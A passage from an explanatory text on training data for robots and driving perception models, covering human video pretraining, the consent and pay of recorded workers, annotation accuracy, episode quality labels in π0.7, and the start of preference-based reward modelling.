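1. The model learned to predict wrist and finger movements from the large video collection, although many of the estimated movements were imprecise.
2. It trained on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and a teleoperated robot had performed, with about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The people wore tracking gloves, and their cameras matched the robot's.
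3. It trained on robot demonstrations of the target task, usually 100 of them.

To measure the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues skipped the second stage and varied the amount in the first. With 1,000 hours of video, the robot completed 30% of the work on average across the test tasks, which included sorting cards and using a syringe. With 20,000 hours it completed 71%. The error in predicting human hand movements fell in a regular way that the paper summarises as

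error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*),

where *D* is the amount of video. The paper gives *D* in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. In thousands of hours the formula makes sense, with the error falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling lowers it by about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues see no diminishing returns in this range, but that holds only per doubling, since the step from 10,000 to 20,000 hours requires ten times as much new video as the step from 1,000 to 2,000.

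The matched recordings mattered most when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 matched human ones, the fully trained model succeeded in 88% of attempts. For unscrewing water bottles, with one robot demonstration per bottle, it succeeded in 55%. Models that had skipped either of the first two stages failed. The label "one-shot" slightly understates the data required, because people still had to record 100 human demonstrations with tracking gloves. Another experiment removed finger movements from the first stage and kept only the wrist. The results were poor on every task, so wrist-only recordings lose much of the benefit.

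More recent results also support combining the sources. 易 reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, used more than 400,000 hours of first-person video along with recordings from handheld grippers and teleoperation. As NVIDIA increased the video from none to the full amount, average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. An industry interviewee in Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* describes a mixture of about 80% human data for pretraining and 20% robot data for fine-tuning.

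It is unclear whether this is enough for a robot to work in any home. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World in June 2026 that the idea was "just very unproven". EgoScale doesn't resolve this, because its evaluators used a picture overlay to give each model the same starting scenes.

### The people in the recordings

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, India. When NPR interviewed her in October 2026, she had just received a head camera for the third time. She learned from the reporter that the footage would train robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She works six days a week from about nine to six and earns $90 a month, roughly 40 cents an hour. NPR found that some workers sign up to record themselves for hourly pay, while many others apparently have to do it without an explanation.

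In Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), market workers said they knew the footage would train robots, and several knew that the robots might eventually do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor with her own shop, accepted the pay knowing this. She was probably freer to refuse than a factory worker whose employer hands out the cameras. In the Chinese garment factory that 易 describes, the workers knew about the extra 10 yuan an hour, but many did not care where the video went.

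Sometimes the money goes to the employer. Rest of World reports that Carson Lin, a data supplier in Dongguan, pays factories for recordings and tells the owners that trained robots will one day work there. Owners who hesitate worry that the devices will slow their workers down. These accounts cover pay and what workers knew in much more detail than whether anyone could refuse without consequences or have footage deleted later.

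Objectways' chief executive, Ravi Shankar, expects robots to cost more than human labour in India, and says Indian clients want robots for jobs they cannot fill, such as tapping rubber trees. That may reassure Kirubakaran for a while, but Objectways also sells recordings to foreign clients, whose labour costs are higher.

The largest programmes are in China. The online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of footage in two years from 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. That averages about 17 hours each, but some participants do far more. Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong province, films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. She told Rest of World that nobody had paid her to cook and do laundry before. JD.com's programme has recruited staff at an elderly care centre, where residents may appear in the footage and should also have a say.

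China also has many halls for teleoperation. The Standard counts at least 30 data-collection facilities by the end of 2025, while Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?* cites more than 50, including planned ones. One in Beijing covers 10,000 square metres and recreates 16 settings at full size, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025).

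Teleoperators usually know what their recordings are for, but the work can be monotonous. Flores says the repetition can cause discomfort, though he insists the job takes critical thinking. Operators don't have to be near the robot. Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots in Massachusetts with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines, and Encord expects to move some of its future remote work to cheaper locations.

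## Labelling sensor data for perception models

A perception model learns from recordings in which people have marked what is there and where. The recordings usually come from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Most of the human work goes into finding useful scenes and marking them correctly, because nobody has to demonstrate a task.

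### What annotators mark

Many driving researchers use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) describe how its developers labelled it in *nuScenes Revisited*. Annotators put a 3D box around each object in two frames per second. Seven numbers define each box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. Each object also has one of 23 classes, attributes such as its activity, and an identifier that stays the same across frames, linking its boxes into a track.

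Boxes don't suit roads or bushes, so for an extension of the dataset, annotators assigned a class to each of 1.1 billion lidar points. They also traced the outlines of objects in a companion set of camera images. Annotators map lanes by drawing them over a view from above, with a tolerance of 10 centimetres. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) also records the painted markings beside each lane and which lanes follow it.

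Traffic lights need a label for their state, but a single image may not show it. For example, a flashing yellow arrow is dark part of the time. *aUToLights* (2023) labelled those dark moments "off" in training images, because its detector processes one image at a time. In the test recordings, it gave both the lit and dark phases the flashing-arrow label, because the tracking software that runs after the detector should recognise the flashing.

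Labelling objects with boxes takes time. The annotators for *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026) sketched a rough box, adjusted it in three flat views and then checked it against the camera image. Labelling a vehicle took about 70 seconds with the tool in *ToosiCubix* (2025), which has people click on parts of the vehicle such as its wheels. At that rate, the 1.4 million boxes listed in *data card nuScenes* would take about 27,000 hours. The nuScenes annotators saved time by letting software fill in boxes between frames.

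### How a label enters the loss

A detector proposes many boxes, each with a probability for every class and for "background". The training program matches these proposals to the labelled boxes and adds up two kinds of error. The class error is −log of the probability the model gave the labelled class, as in the imitation objective. The box error grows with the distance between the predicted and labelled coordinates. The program computes a class error for each pixel when the labels are outlines, and for each point when they are on lidar data.

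Training treats a proposal that matches no label as background. Suppose the model gives a proposal containing a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "background". The classification loss is 0.11 if the annotator labelled the pedestrian. If the annotator missed them, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the model to classify similar-looking people as background. The robotaxi company Waymo therefore marks some areas, such as the far side of a highway, as zones without labels, so that developers can leave them out of the loss.

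### What the class list leaves out

Wilson and colleagues count 3 classes in KITTI, an influential driving dataset from 2012, 4 in Waymo's dataset, 23 in nuScenes and 30 in their own dataset. Waymo's 3D labels class a bus as a vehicle, so a detector trained only on them cannot output "bus". Developers may also discard distinctions that annotators made. The nuScenes labels separate articulated buses from rigid ones, but the class table in *nuScenes* (2020) merges the two for the detection task and drops ambulances and police cars.

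School buses show how labels can omit information that a driver needs. Under the US rules that *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) summarises, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The "bus" class in *Mixed Signals* (2025) includes both school buses and city buses. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* has a school bus class whose definition mentions the stop sign and flashing lights, but none of the 26 classes records whether they are in use. A detector could get a perfect score on that benchmark and still give the same output for a parked school bus and one that is letting children off.

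A developer could fix this by adding an attribute to every school bus in every frame: arm in, arm out or cannot tell. Without the last option, annotators would have to guess when the arm is on the hidden side of the bus, and the model would learn their guesses.

A system that perceives its surroundings correctly must still decide how to act. In the cases behind NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on because the software judged that the cars were in the way. A more detailed list of object classes would probably not have prevented this.

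### Finding the frames worth labelling

According to *SMc2f* (2026), a single self-driving car can produce terabytes of data per hour, most of it routine driving. Developers therefore need to choose what to label, and in active learning they use the model's own predictions to help them do so. Labelling a vehicle that the model rates 52% bus and 48% truck is usually more useful than labelling one it rates 99% car.

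Selecting images only by a model's uncertainty tends to miss its confident mistakes, though. If a model classifies every school bus as a truck with high confidence, this method will never select one for labelling. Fong and colleagues used a detector's uncertainty to select about 75% of the 93,000 images in nuImages, with extra weight on rare classes and bad weather, and drew the other 25% at random to keep the set representative. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) applies active learning to individual objects, so annotators can box one unusual van without boxing every parked car in the frame.

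Fleet mining searches existing recordings for particular situations. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo combined hand-written rules with multimodal language models to sort rare scenes from millions of miles of driving into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) reviews the weaknesses of common search methods. A trigger such as hard braking flags a whole scene because of one brief event. Searching object tracks is efficient but can only use what the bounding boxes record. It could find a stationary bus with cars waiting behind it, but not an extended stop arm.

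Searching in plain language is more flexible but hard to get right. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) wrote 10,000 descriptions of events in 1,000 driving logs and found that off-the-shelf vision-language models were poor at locating the events. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) uses a language model to write a search program, which can call a vision-language model when the tracks aren't enough. The system then runs the program on real logs and uses the results to fix errors. Small differences in wording still matter, since "passing" and "overtaking" can mean different things.

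### Rules, agreement and disputes

Annotators need rules for ambiguous cases. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) labels cyclists, e-scooter riders and pedestrians in Gothenburg. Under its rules, someone waiting on a bicycle at a red light is a cyclist, but someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian plus a separate bicycle. In a crowded bicycle rack, annotators box only the closest and clearest bicycle.

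To find out whether people apply the rules in the same way, developers have two or more of them label the same images. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose two annotators each look at 1,000 pictures of school buses, and each marks the stop arm as out in 100 of them, with 80 pictures in common. They agree on those 80 and on 880 pictures with the arm in, which makes 96%. But if each had given 100 "out" labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

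κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Rasch and Pai had three annotators label 258 images independently and found an average kappa of 0.82. Kappa was 0.92 for cyclists but 0.76 for stationary bicycles, and it rose from 0.78 for small objects to 0.96 for large ones. The average intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.89. The same placement error lowers this measure more for small boxes. If two annotators draw identical square boxes but one is shifted 10 pixels sideways, the result is 0.82 for boxes 100 pixels wide but only 0.5 for boxes 30 pixels wide.

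High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee correct labels. The annotators of *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, reached a multi-annotator kappa of 0.86 on vehicle classes, but their combined labels had a false-negative rate of 15.7% when compared with expert labels. The kappa measured agreement only on classes, so it didn't account for vehicles that no annotator had boxed.

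BMD-45 settled disagreements about an object's class by majority vote and averaged the annotators' bounding boxes. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each class, which a majority vote discards. If 8 of 11 annotators call an object a van and 3 call it a truck, the soft label is 0.73 van and 0.27 truck. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the written labelling rule probably needs changing.

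After retraining on the new labels, the developer should also test the model on all the old classes, since fine-tuning for stop arms could make it worse at recognising cyclists. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a test for such forgetting in driving models. The researchers used a language model to list what each scene contained, scored the items by rarity and, after checking by hand, selected 1,000 scenes. The test scenes must also be separate from the training scenes. Rasch and Pai kept all frames of a scene in the same set, because neighbouring frames show the same people.

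### Automatic labels with human review

Many annotators now correct a model's labels instead of starting from an unlabelled image. Rasch and Pai trained a detector on a small set of web images, had it label a batch of their dataset, and corrected the labels. They retrained the detector and repeated the process until they had covered the whole dataset. They then trained the best model on the corrected data and reviewed every place where its predictions differed from the labels.

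Software can also draw the boxes without initial human input. *AmodalBox* (2026) estimates the full 3D box of a partly hidden object by generating a 3D model of the object and fitting the model to the sensor data. It labelled the nuScenes training scenes in about 50 hours on four GPUs. Its boxes still need checking. On a sample of 50 scenes, it scored 31.4 out of 100 in mean average precision, which measures how well a system finds objects and places them accurately while raising few false alarms. Without a step to remove duplicates and match objects across cameras, it scored 29.2 and produced about a third more boxes per frame.

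A reviewer checking a model's labels may accept a wrong one because it is already there. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), box adjustments made up about 1.6% of annotations, new boxes 1.3% and deletions 6.7%. Either the model's labels were very good or people didn't look hard enough for what it missed. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues measured this bias directly by showing a suggested class to only some annotators. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the average probability of the suggested class by 16.8 percentage points. On KITTI's street scenes, it had no such effect. Developers of household robots may therefore want to have some images labelled from scratch as a check.

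### How many labels are wrong

Penquitt and colleagues also re-annotated four widely used datasets. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, two people worked on each box, and at least 11 judged each object's class. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects that either set of labels had missed. In the street scenes of Cityscapes, the original labels missed 11.1% of objects and the new labels missed 3.8%. In KITTI, the figures were 41.5% and 11.6%.

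The KITTI figure overstates the original annotators' errors, because it includes objects in regions they had deliberately marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% confidence in the class, missing boxes fell to 2.4% of the original number, while misplaced boxes came to 5.5% and wrong classes to 1.2%. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) also found missing boxes in KITTI, where manual correction of 97 images raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955.

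A standard detector trained on KITTI's original labels had an average precision of 74.7 against those labels but only 26.7 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This is probably because the KITTI-trained detector had learned to overlook the same objects as the annotators, while Grounding DINO had been finding real objects that were missing from the old labels and so counted as false alarms. On the other three datasets, every model's score changed by less than 10 points, and the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

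Lidar labels can be wrong even when the annotator is careful. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. If the annotator fits the car's box to points from the wrong moment, the box is in the wrong place. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined 10 sequences from each of three datasets and found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel. When they added errors of this size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, a detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, more than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best model. They didn't retrain the detector, so the experiment doesn't show how such errors affect training.

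Software can help find such errors, but less than earlier results suggested. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports good results for a method trained on simulated errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested three other methods on the real errors they had found, and all three did worse than listing the detector's most confident predictions that had no matching label. On KITTI, even this list was right only 57% of the time and missed 38% of the errors.

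### A rare class in numbers

Suppose a school bus with its stop arm out appears in 0.1% of frames, and a developer wants 500 separate encounters. If each lasts 20 seconds and the developer keeps two frames per second, the encounters make up 20,000 frames. To get them, the developer would have to collect 20 million frames, or about 2,800 hours of driving.

Now suppose annotators check each of a million frames for a school bus with its arm out, and 1,000 of the frames contain one. If 2% of all answers are wrong, the annotators find 980 of the 1,000 but also label 19,980 other frames "yes", so fewer than 5% of the "yes" labels are correct. Two annotators who made such errors independently would agree on 96% of frames, as in the earlier example, but their kappa would be only 0.04.

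Searching first helps a lot. Suppose a rough filter picks out 10,000 frames that include 800 of the 1,000 real cases. Annotators now check about 12 frames for each real case instead of 1,000. With the same 2% error rate, they produce 784 correct "yes" labels and 184 wrong ones, so 81% are correct. If a second person checks only those 968 labels and also errs 2% of the time, about 768 correct labels and 4 wrong ones remain. The filter still misses 200 cases, which may be the hardest ones, such as buses at dusk, so some random sampling is needed to find them.

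Overall accuracy would show almost none of this. The table compares three models on the million frames, first against the true answers and then against labels with 2% random errors.

| Model | Extended arms found | Accuracy, true answers | Accuracy, labels with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 0% | 99.90% | 97.90% |
| Finds 900 of 1,000, with 500 false alarms | 90% | 99.94% | 97.94% |
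| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 98.00% |

Scored against the faulty labels, a perfect model and one that never detects a stop arm differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The developer can tell them apart with a test set in which people have checked every stop-arm label, by measuring the share of extended arms each model finds and its number of false alarms.

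## Training on demonstrations of uneven quality

The coffee-pouring episode described earlier contains a failed grasp followed by a successful one, and an annotator marked the failure. The developer still has to decide how training should use such marks. One option is to discard poor recordings. Another is to give them less weight, so that each recorded action chunk counts *w* times in the imitation objective:

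maximise the average of *w* × log π(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*).

A weight of 0 amounts to discarding the chunk. The remaining option is to keep every recording at full weight and add labels that say how the person or robot performed the task. These labels are called episode metadata, and the policy receives them as an extra input *m*, much like the instruction:

maximise the average of log π(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*, *m*).

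### One grasp in 100 demonstrations

Suppose a developer has 100 demonstrations of folding a shirt. In the 60 good ones, the operator grips the cloth 1 centimetre from the edge and the fold comes out straight. In the 40 poor ones, the operator grips it 6 centimetres from the edge and the fold comes out crooked. Regression predicts the average distance, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 centimetres, which no operator used.

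An expressive action model, such as one trained with flow matching, can represent the two grasps separately. But it also reproduces their proportions in the training data, so it uses the poor grasp 40% of the time. *AWLS* (2026) shows a similar pattern with 50 clean and 50 artificially noisy demonstrations of a simulated task. Plain imitation produced both clean and noisy movements, while a method that weights actions by a learned estimate of their quality stayed close to the clean demonstrations.

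Mixing good and bad demonstrations does more damage in longer tasks. If a fold takes three grasps and the policy independently has a 60% chance of choosing a good one each time, all three are good only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time. The table compares the options, assuming perfect labels and a model that learns its data exactly.

| Treatment of the 40 poor demonstrations | Grasp predicted by regression | Good grasps, expressive model | Three good grasps in a row |
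|---|---|---|---|
| Keep without labels | 3.0 cm | 60% | 22% |
| Give a weight of one quarter | 1.7 cm | 86% | 63% |
| Discard | 1.0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| Label all 100 and request "good" | 1.0 cm | 100% | 100% |

Training favours using the label for the same reason it favoured following the instruction in the folding-and-bagging example. Here the label raises the best possible average score for the choice of grasp from −0.67 to nearly 0.

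Discarding and labelling seem equally good in this example only because it ignores everything else in the recordings. Suppose 10 of the shirts were crumpled, and 8 of those were in the poor group because crumpled shirts are harder to fold. Discarding leaves 2 examples of crumpled shirts, while labelling keeps all 10. Only 2 of the 10 show good handling, though, so the model has to combine what it learned about crumpled cloth with good grasps from other recordings.

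### What discarding removes

Some recordings should be discarded. The developers of LingBot-VLA 2.0 filtered about 90,000 hours of robot data down to 50,000, according to *From Foundation to Application* (2026). Among other things, they removed recordings in which the video did not match the recorded joint positions. A quality label would not make these recordings usable, because they pair images with the wrong actions.

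Discarding recordings that are merely clumsy is harder to justify. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, used 300 successful simulated demonstrations from six operators of varying skill. On one task, a policy trained on all 300 succeeded 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the shortest 150 and 70.7% for a random 150. Length was therefore a useful guide to quality, but using all the demonstrations did at least as well. In the main comparisons, no selection beat the full set by a statistically significant margin, although the results don't rule out modest gains. The study doesn't show what happens with failed demonstrations, because it included none.

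Discarding whole episodes also loses the recoveries in them, as happened at Encord. But *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robotics competition in which one team found that errors filled much of its imperfect recordings and recoveries were short. With a small dataset, removing such episodes could therefore still be the better choice. Labelling parts of an episode separately would avoid having to choose between keeping the errors and losing the recoveries.

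### How π0.7 uses episode metadata

π0.7, released in April 2026, is the most prominent example of the labelling approach. Ai and colleagues trained it on failed demonstrations, on successful ones with many mistakes, and on rollouts by earlier models. Some of the rollouts came from π*0.6 specialists, which had each learned one task through reinforcement learning, that is, by training on the outcomes of their own attempts. The metadata has three parts.

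| Label | Value in training | Value requested when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps | The 15th percentile of episode lengths for that task |
| Quality | A person's score for the whole episode, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether a person marked a mistake in this segment | False |

The coffee episode had 1,200 actions after trimming, so its speed label would be 1000. All 1,200 actions would share that label and the same quality score, but only the 75 in the failed grasp would be labeled "Mistake: true". The model could therefore learn from the recovery without learning to copy the failed grasp.

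The speed label counts time steps, so the duration it represents depends on how often the robot acts. A label of 2000 covers episodes of 1,750 to 2,250 steps. Such an episode lasts about 40 seconds on most of the robots, which act 50 times a second, but about 100 seconds on the larger UR5e arms, which act 20 times a second.

Requesting the 15th percentile means asking for an episode about as long as the 15th shortest out of 100. Ai and colleagues don't explain this choice, but there would be few examples of the very shortest lengths, and some attempts may be short because they failed early. *EgoOddball* (2026), a study of early warning for robot failures, recommends comparing the lengths of successful and failed episodes within each task.

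During training, the developers leave out all the metadata 15% of the time and also drop each label separately with a probability of 5%. If these omissions are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three labels (0.85 × 0.95³). Because of the omissions, the model learns to act with any subset of the labels, and the developers can strengthen the labels' influence when the robot runs.

### Classifier-free guidance

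A model trained with and without labels can make both predictions for the same scene. Classifier-free guidance, a technique widely used in image generation, exaggerates the difference between them. At each step from noise to action, π0.7 can follow

∇ log π(*A* | *o*, *C*) + β [∇ log π(*A* | *o*, *C*) − ∇ log π(*A* | *o*, *C*₀)].

Here *C* is the full prompt, *C*₀ is the prompt without metadata, and ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the actions raises their log-probability fastest. The weight β sets the strength of the effect, and at β = 0 the model just follows the full prompt. Ai and colleagues use values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

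In flow matching, the program can apply the same correction to the predicted direction from noise to action. Suppose the starting noise in the shirt example is 0. With the label "good", the model's first prediction is 1, towards the good grasp. Without the label it is 3, because the noise doesn't yet favour either grasp and the model predicts their average. With β = 1.7, the guided direction is

1 + 1.7 × (1 − 3) = −2.4,

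which points past the edge of the cloth. The robot doesn't move yet, since this is only the first step of the calculation. As the value gets closer to the good grasp, the two predictions converge, the correction fades, and the result ends up near 1 centimetre. A much larger β could overshoot too far for the remaining steps to correct, which may be why the developers chose moderate values.

Guidance can also compensate for wrong labels. Suppose annotators mislabel a tenth of the good demonstrations and a tenth of the poor ones. The "good" pile then holds 54 good demonstrations and 4 poor ones, so a model that learned this data exactly would choose the good grasp 93% of the time on request. Guided sampling approximately multiplies the probability of each action by

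[π(*A* | *o*, *C*) / π(*A* | *o*, *C*₀)]^β

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio is 0.93/0.60 for the good grasp and 0.07/0.40 for the poor one. With β = 1.7, the chance of a good grasp rises to about 99.8%.

### The laundry experiment and the ablations

Ai and colleagues tested whether metadata makes poor data useful. They sorted their operators' recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by fold quality and speed, then trained eight models from scratch, on the top 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it, each with and without metadata. The models trained with metadata kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas adding the lower-quality recordings could make the models trained without metadata worse. The paper shows the size of these trends only in a chart.

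This is good evidence for labelling demonstrations by quality rather than discarding the weaker ones, since training on only the top 30% is a strict filter. But the experiment didn't include weighting. It also used only recordings by human operators, so it doesn't show whether labels make a robot's own failed attempts useful too.

Two ablations, versions of the model with one ingredient removed, come closer to answering that question. One had no metadata and the other had no rollouts from autonomous evaluations. The full model did better than both on all four tasks tested (folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building a box). The gap was largest in throughput, the number of successes per hour. The full model also roughly matched the π*0.6 specialists' success rates, and its throughput was higher than theirs on the button-up shirt and the box.

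The ablations leave the cause of the improvement uncertain. As *EgoOddball* points out, removing all the metadata at once doesn't isolate the effect of the speed label. A model without metadata also can't use guidance on it, so some of the gap may come from guidance. Removing the evaluation data removed both the failures and the specialists' skilled rollouts. Ai and colleagues themselves credit the specialists' experience for much of π0.7's speed and robustness on these tasks, so the benefit could have come mostly from additional good examples.

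### Tests by other groups

All these results come from the model's developer, and outsiders can't easily repeat them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a hosted service that lets other companies fine-tune and run its latest models. Those companies can test a finished model on their own robots, but repeating the laundry comparison would require training new models on Physical Intelligence's recordings. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new one of π0.7's kitchen tasks was, but it relies on Physical Intelligence's own report for the effect of metadata.

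The closest independent test is by Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They compared filtering, weighting and π0.7-style quality labels on the same 5,000 simulated demonstrations, using three different VLAs. Their quality scores came from the simulator's record of progress towards the goal:

- Filtering kept the better half of the data.
- Weighting used *w* = e^(10Δ), capped at 2, where Δ is the change in progress over a window of ten frames. A chunk with no progress gets a weight of 1, and one that loses a tenth of the total progress gets 0.37.
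- Labelling added a quality score from 1 to 5 to each instruction, and the policy later received a request for 5.

All the models were then trained on demonstrations of 24 target tasks. Compared with plain imitation, labelling whole episodes raised the success rate from 57.4% to 58.0% for π0.5, from 5.1% to 8.8% for SmolVLA and from 25.8% to 27.8% for X-VLA. No method was best for every model, and X-VLA did better with filtering than with labels in all four matched comparisons. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per model, labels did better than plain imitation in six of nine cases, tied in one and did worse in two.

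On a real robot, the benefit of labels almost disappeared. Simulated pretraining without labels raised success from 9.6% to 31.7%, and adding labels raised it to 32.5%, a difference of two successes with 240 trials per policy.

This weakens the case for labels as a general remedy, but it isn't a direct test of π0.7's method. Yan and colleagues used one automatic label, while π0.7 used three that included human judgments. They also had far less data and did not use classifier-free guidance. In 15 of 18 comparisons, they found that keeping the label "5" on every target demonstration during fine-tuning worked better than dropping the label.

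Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, report larger gains. They used a formula to measure a quality such as speed or steadiness, divided successful episodes into four equal groups by that measure, and trained the policy with each episode's group number as a label. They then had the robot make new attempts with the best label requested, added the successful ones to the data, recalculated every label and retrained the policy.

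In one real-robot task, carrying a tray of wine glasses, human operators had succeeded in only 50 of 382 attempts. Plain imitation of those 50 successes gave a success rate of 30.7%. With labels and repeated rounds of new data, the success rate reached 42.0%, and the average tilt of the tray fell from 3.8 to 2.8 degrees. In a second task, the robot picked cans from a conveyor belt, and throughput rose from 8.2 to 13.0 cans a minute. A policy trained on only the best 20% of episodes also received new data in each round, but its throughput fell from 8.3 to 6.3. The final gains reflect both the labels and the new data, but the labelled policy already did better than plain imitation on both tasks before the first round of new data.

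Kang and colleagues also tried adding failed attempts as low-quality data, and performance got worse. This result conflicts with π0.7's use of failures, possibly because π0.7 also marks which segments contain mistakes, but neither group tested this explanation. More data or a larger model could also explain the difference.

Finer quality labels didn't help much either. In one simulated task, dividing the episodes into more than four quality groups made the policy slightly faster but less successful. With four groups, the best label covers about a quarter of the episodes, so the policy has more examples to learn that label from.

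### What a quality label measures

Speed labels take almost no effort because software can count time steps. Somebody has to watch the recordings to label quality and mistakes, and Ai and colleagues describe their mistake labels as coarse. A learned model can do some of this labeling, as in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026), which includes a separate label for uncertain cases.

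Prompting π0.7 for quality 5 steers it toward the kind of work that scorers gave a 5. If they gave a 5 to tight, flat folds, it will tend to fold that way even for an owner who prefers loose ones. The owner can ask for a slower fold, because speed has its own label, but not for a looser one unless an instruction or another label describes it. Written scoring rules help scorers agree, but the style they choose may not suit every home.

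Scoring formulas also favor some demonstrations over others. Yan and colleagues warn that their progress score may undervalue necessary preparation and recoveries. The version used for the results above had a correlation of 0.53 with human judgments on 50 demonstrations. Even accurate judgments of skill can lead to a worse choice of training data. *CUPID* (2025) reports a box-tucking task in which selecting the higher-quality demonstrations lowered performance, because they taught a strategy that was brittle when the robot used it.

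Labels based on results can also credit actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose operators place 50 folded shirts carefully on a pile and 40 stay there, then toss another 50 and 25 stay. Tosses account for 25 of the 65 successes, so a model asked for a success would toss the shirt 38% of the time, although tossing fails half the time and careful placement fails only a fifth of the time. With guidance at β = 1.7, it would still toss about 22% of the time. A human scorer could correct for this by marking down every toss, including those that stayed on the pile. Another remedy is to have a model estimate how much each action improved the chance of success and use that estimate as the label.

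## Learning from ratings and comparisons

Judging an action is often easier than performing it. Someone who couldn't steer two robot arms to fold a shirt neatly can still see which of two folded shirts is tidier. A driving expert can say how a car should have avoided a falling scooter, though nobody would stage the fall to record a demonstration. Similarly, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two written answers than to write an expert one.

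Raters can also judge actions that nobody took. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* that a driving log contains one trajectory (a path with its timing) per scene, so the other reasonable choices have no quality label. A rater can supply one, for example by confirming that a driver who waited behind a parked van could also have pulled out. But if a rater compares two videos in which the robot drops a cup, knowing which attempt was better doesn't show the robot how to hold the cup.

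### From choices to scores

Two people who agree that one fold is better may still give it different marks out of ten. A comparison avoids this problem because each rater only has to pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn these choices into scores. It gives each attempt a positive strength and assumes that the chance of preferring attempt A to attempt B is A's share of their combined strength. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, raters prefer A 75% of the time.

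Writing each strength as e^*r* lets the score *r* be any number, which suits a neural network:

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by e^*r*(A). If A scores 1 point more than B, the result is 1 / (1 + 0.37), so raters prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

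The model's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, so a developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether both attempts were good or both were dangerous. The model also places all attempts on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. But raters who compare A with B on speed and A with C on neatness might prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

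### Two ways to train on comparisons

The first way is to train a reward model, a network that scores an attempt. For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen attempt 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first of two folds, the average loss is smallest when the model scores that fold higher by log(73/27), or about 1 point.

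Engineers then train the policy π to

maximise the average of *r*(*A*) − β × log [π(*A*) / π₀(*A*)],

where *A* is a trajectory that the policy produces and π₀ is the policy before this training. The second term penalises drifting away from π₀. Without it, the policy could wander into movements unlike anything people compared, where the reward model may give high scores for no good reason.

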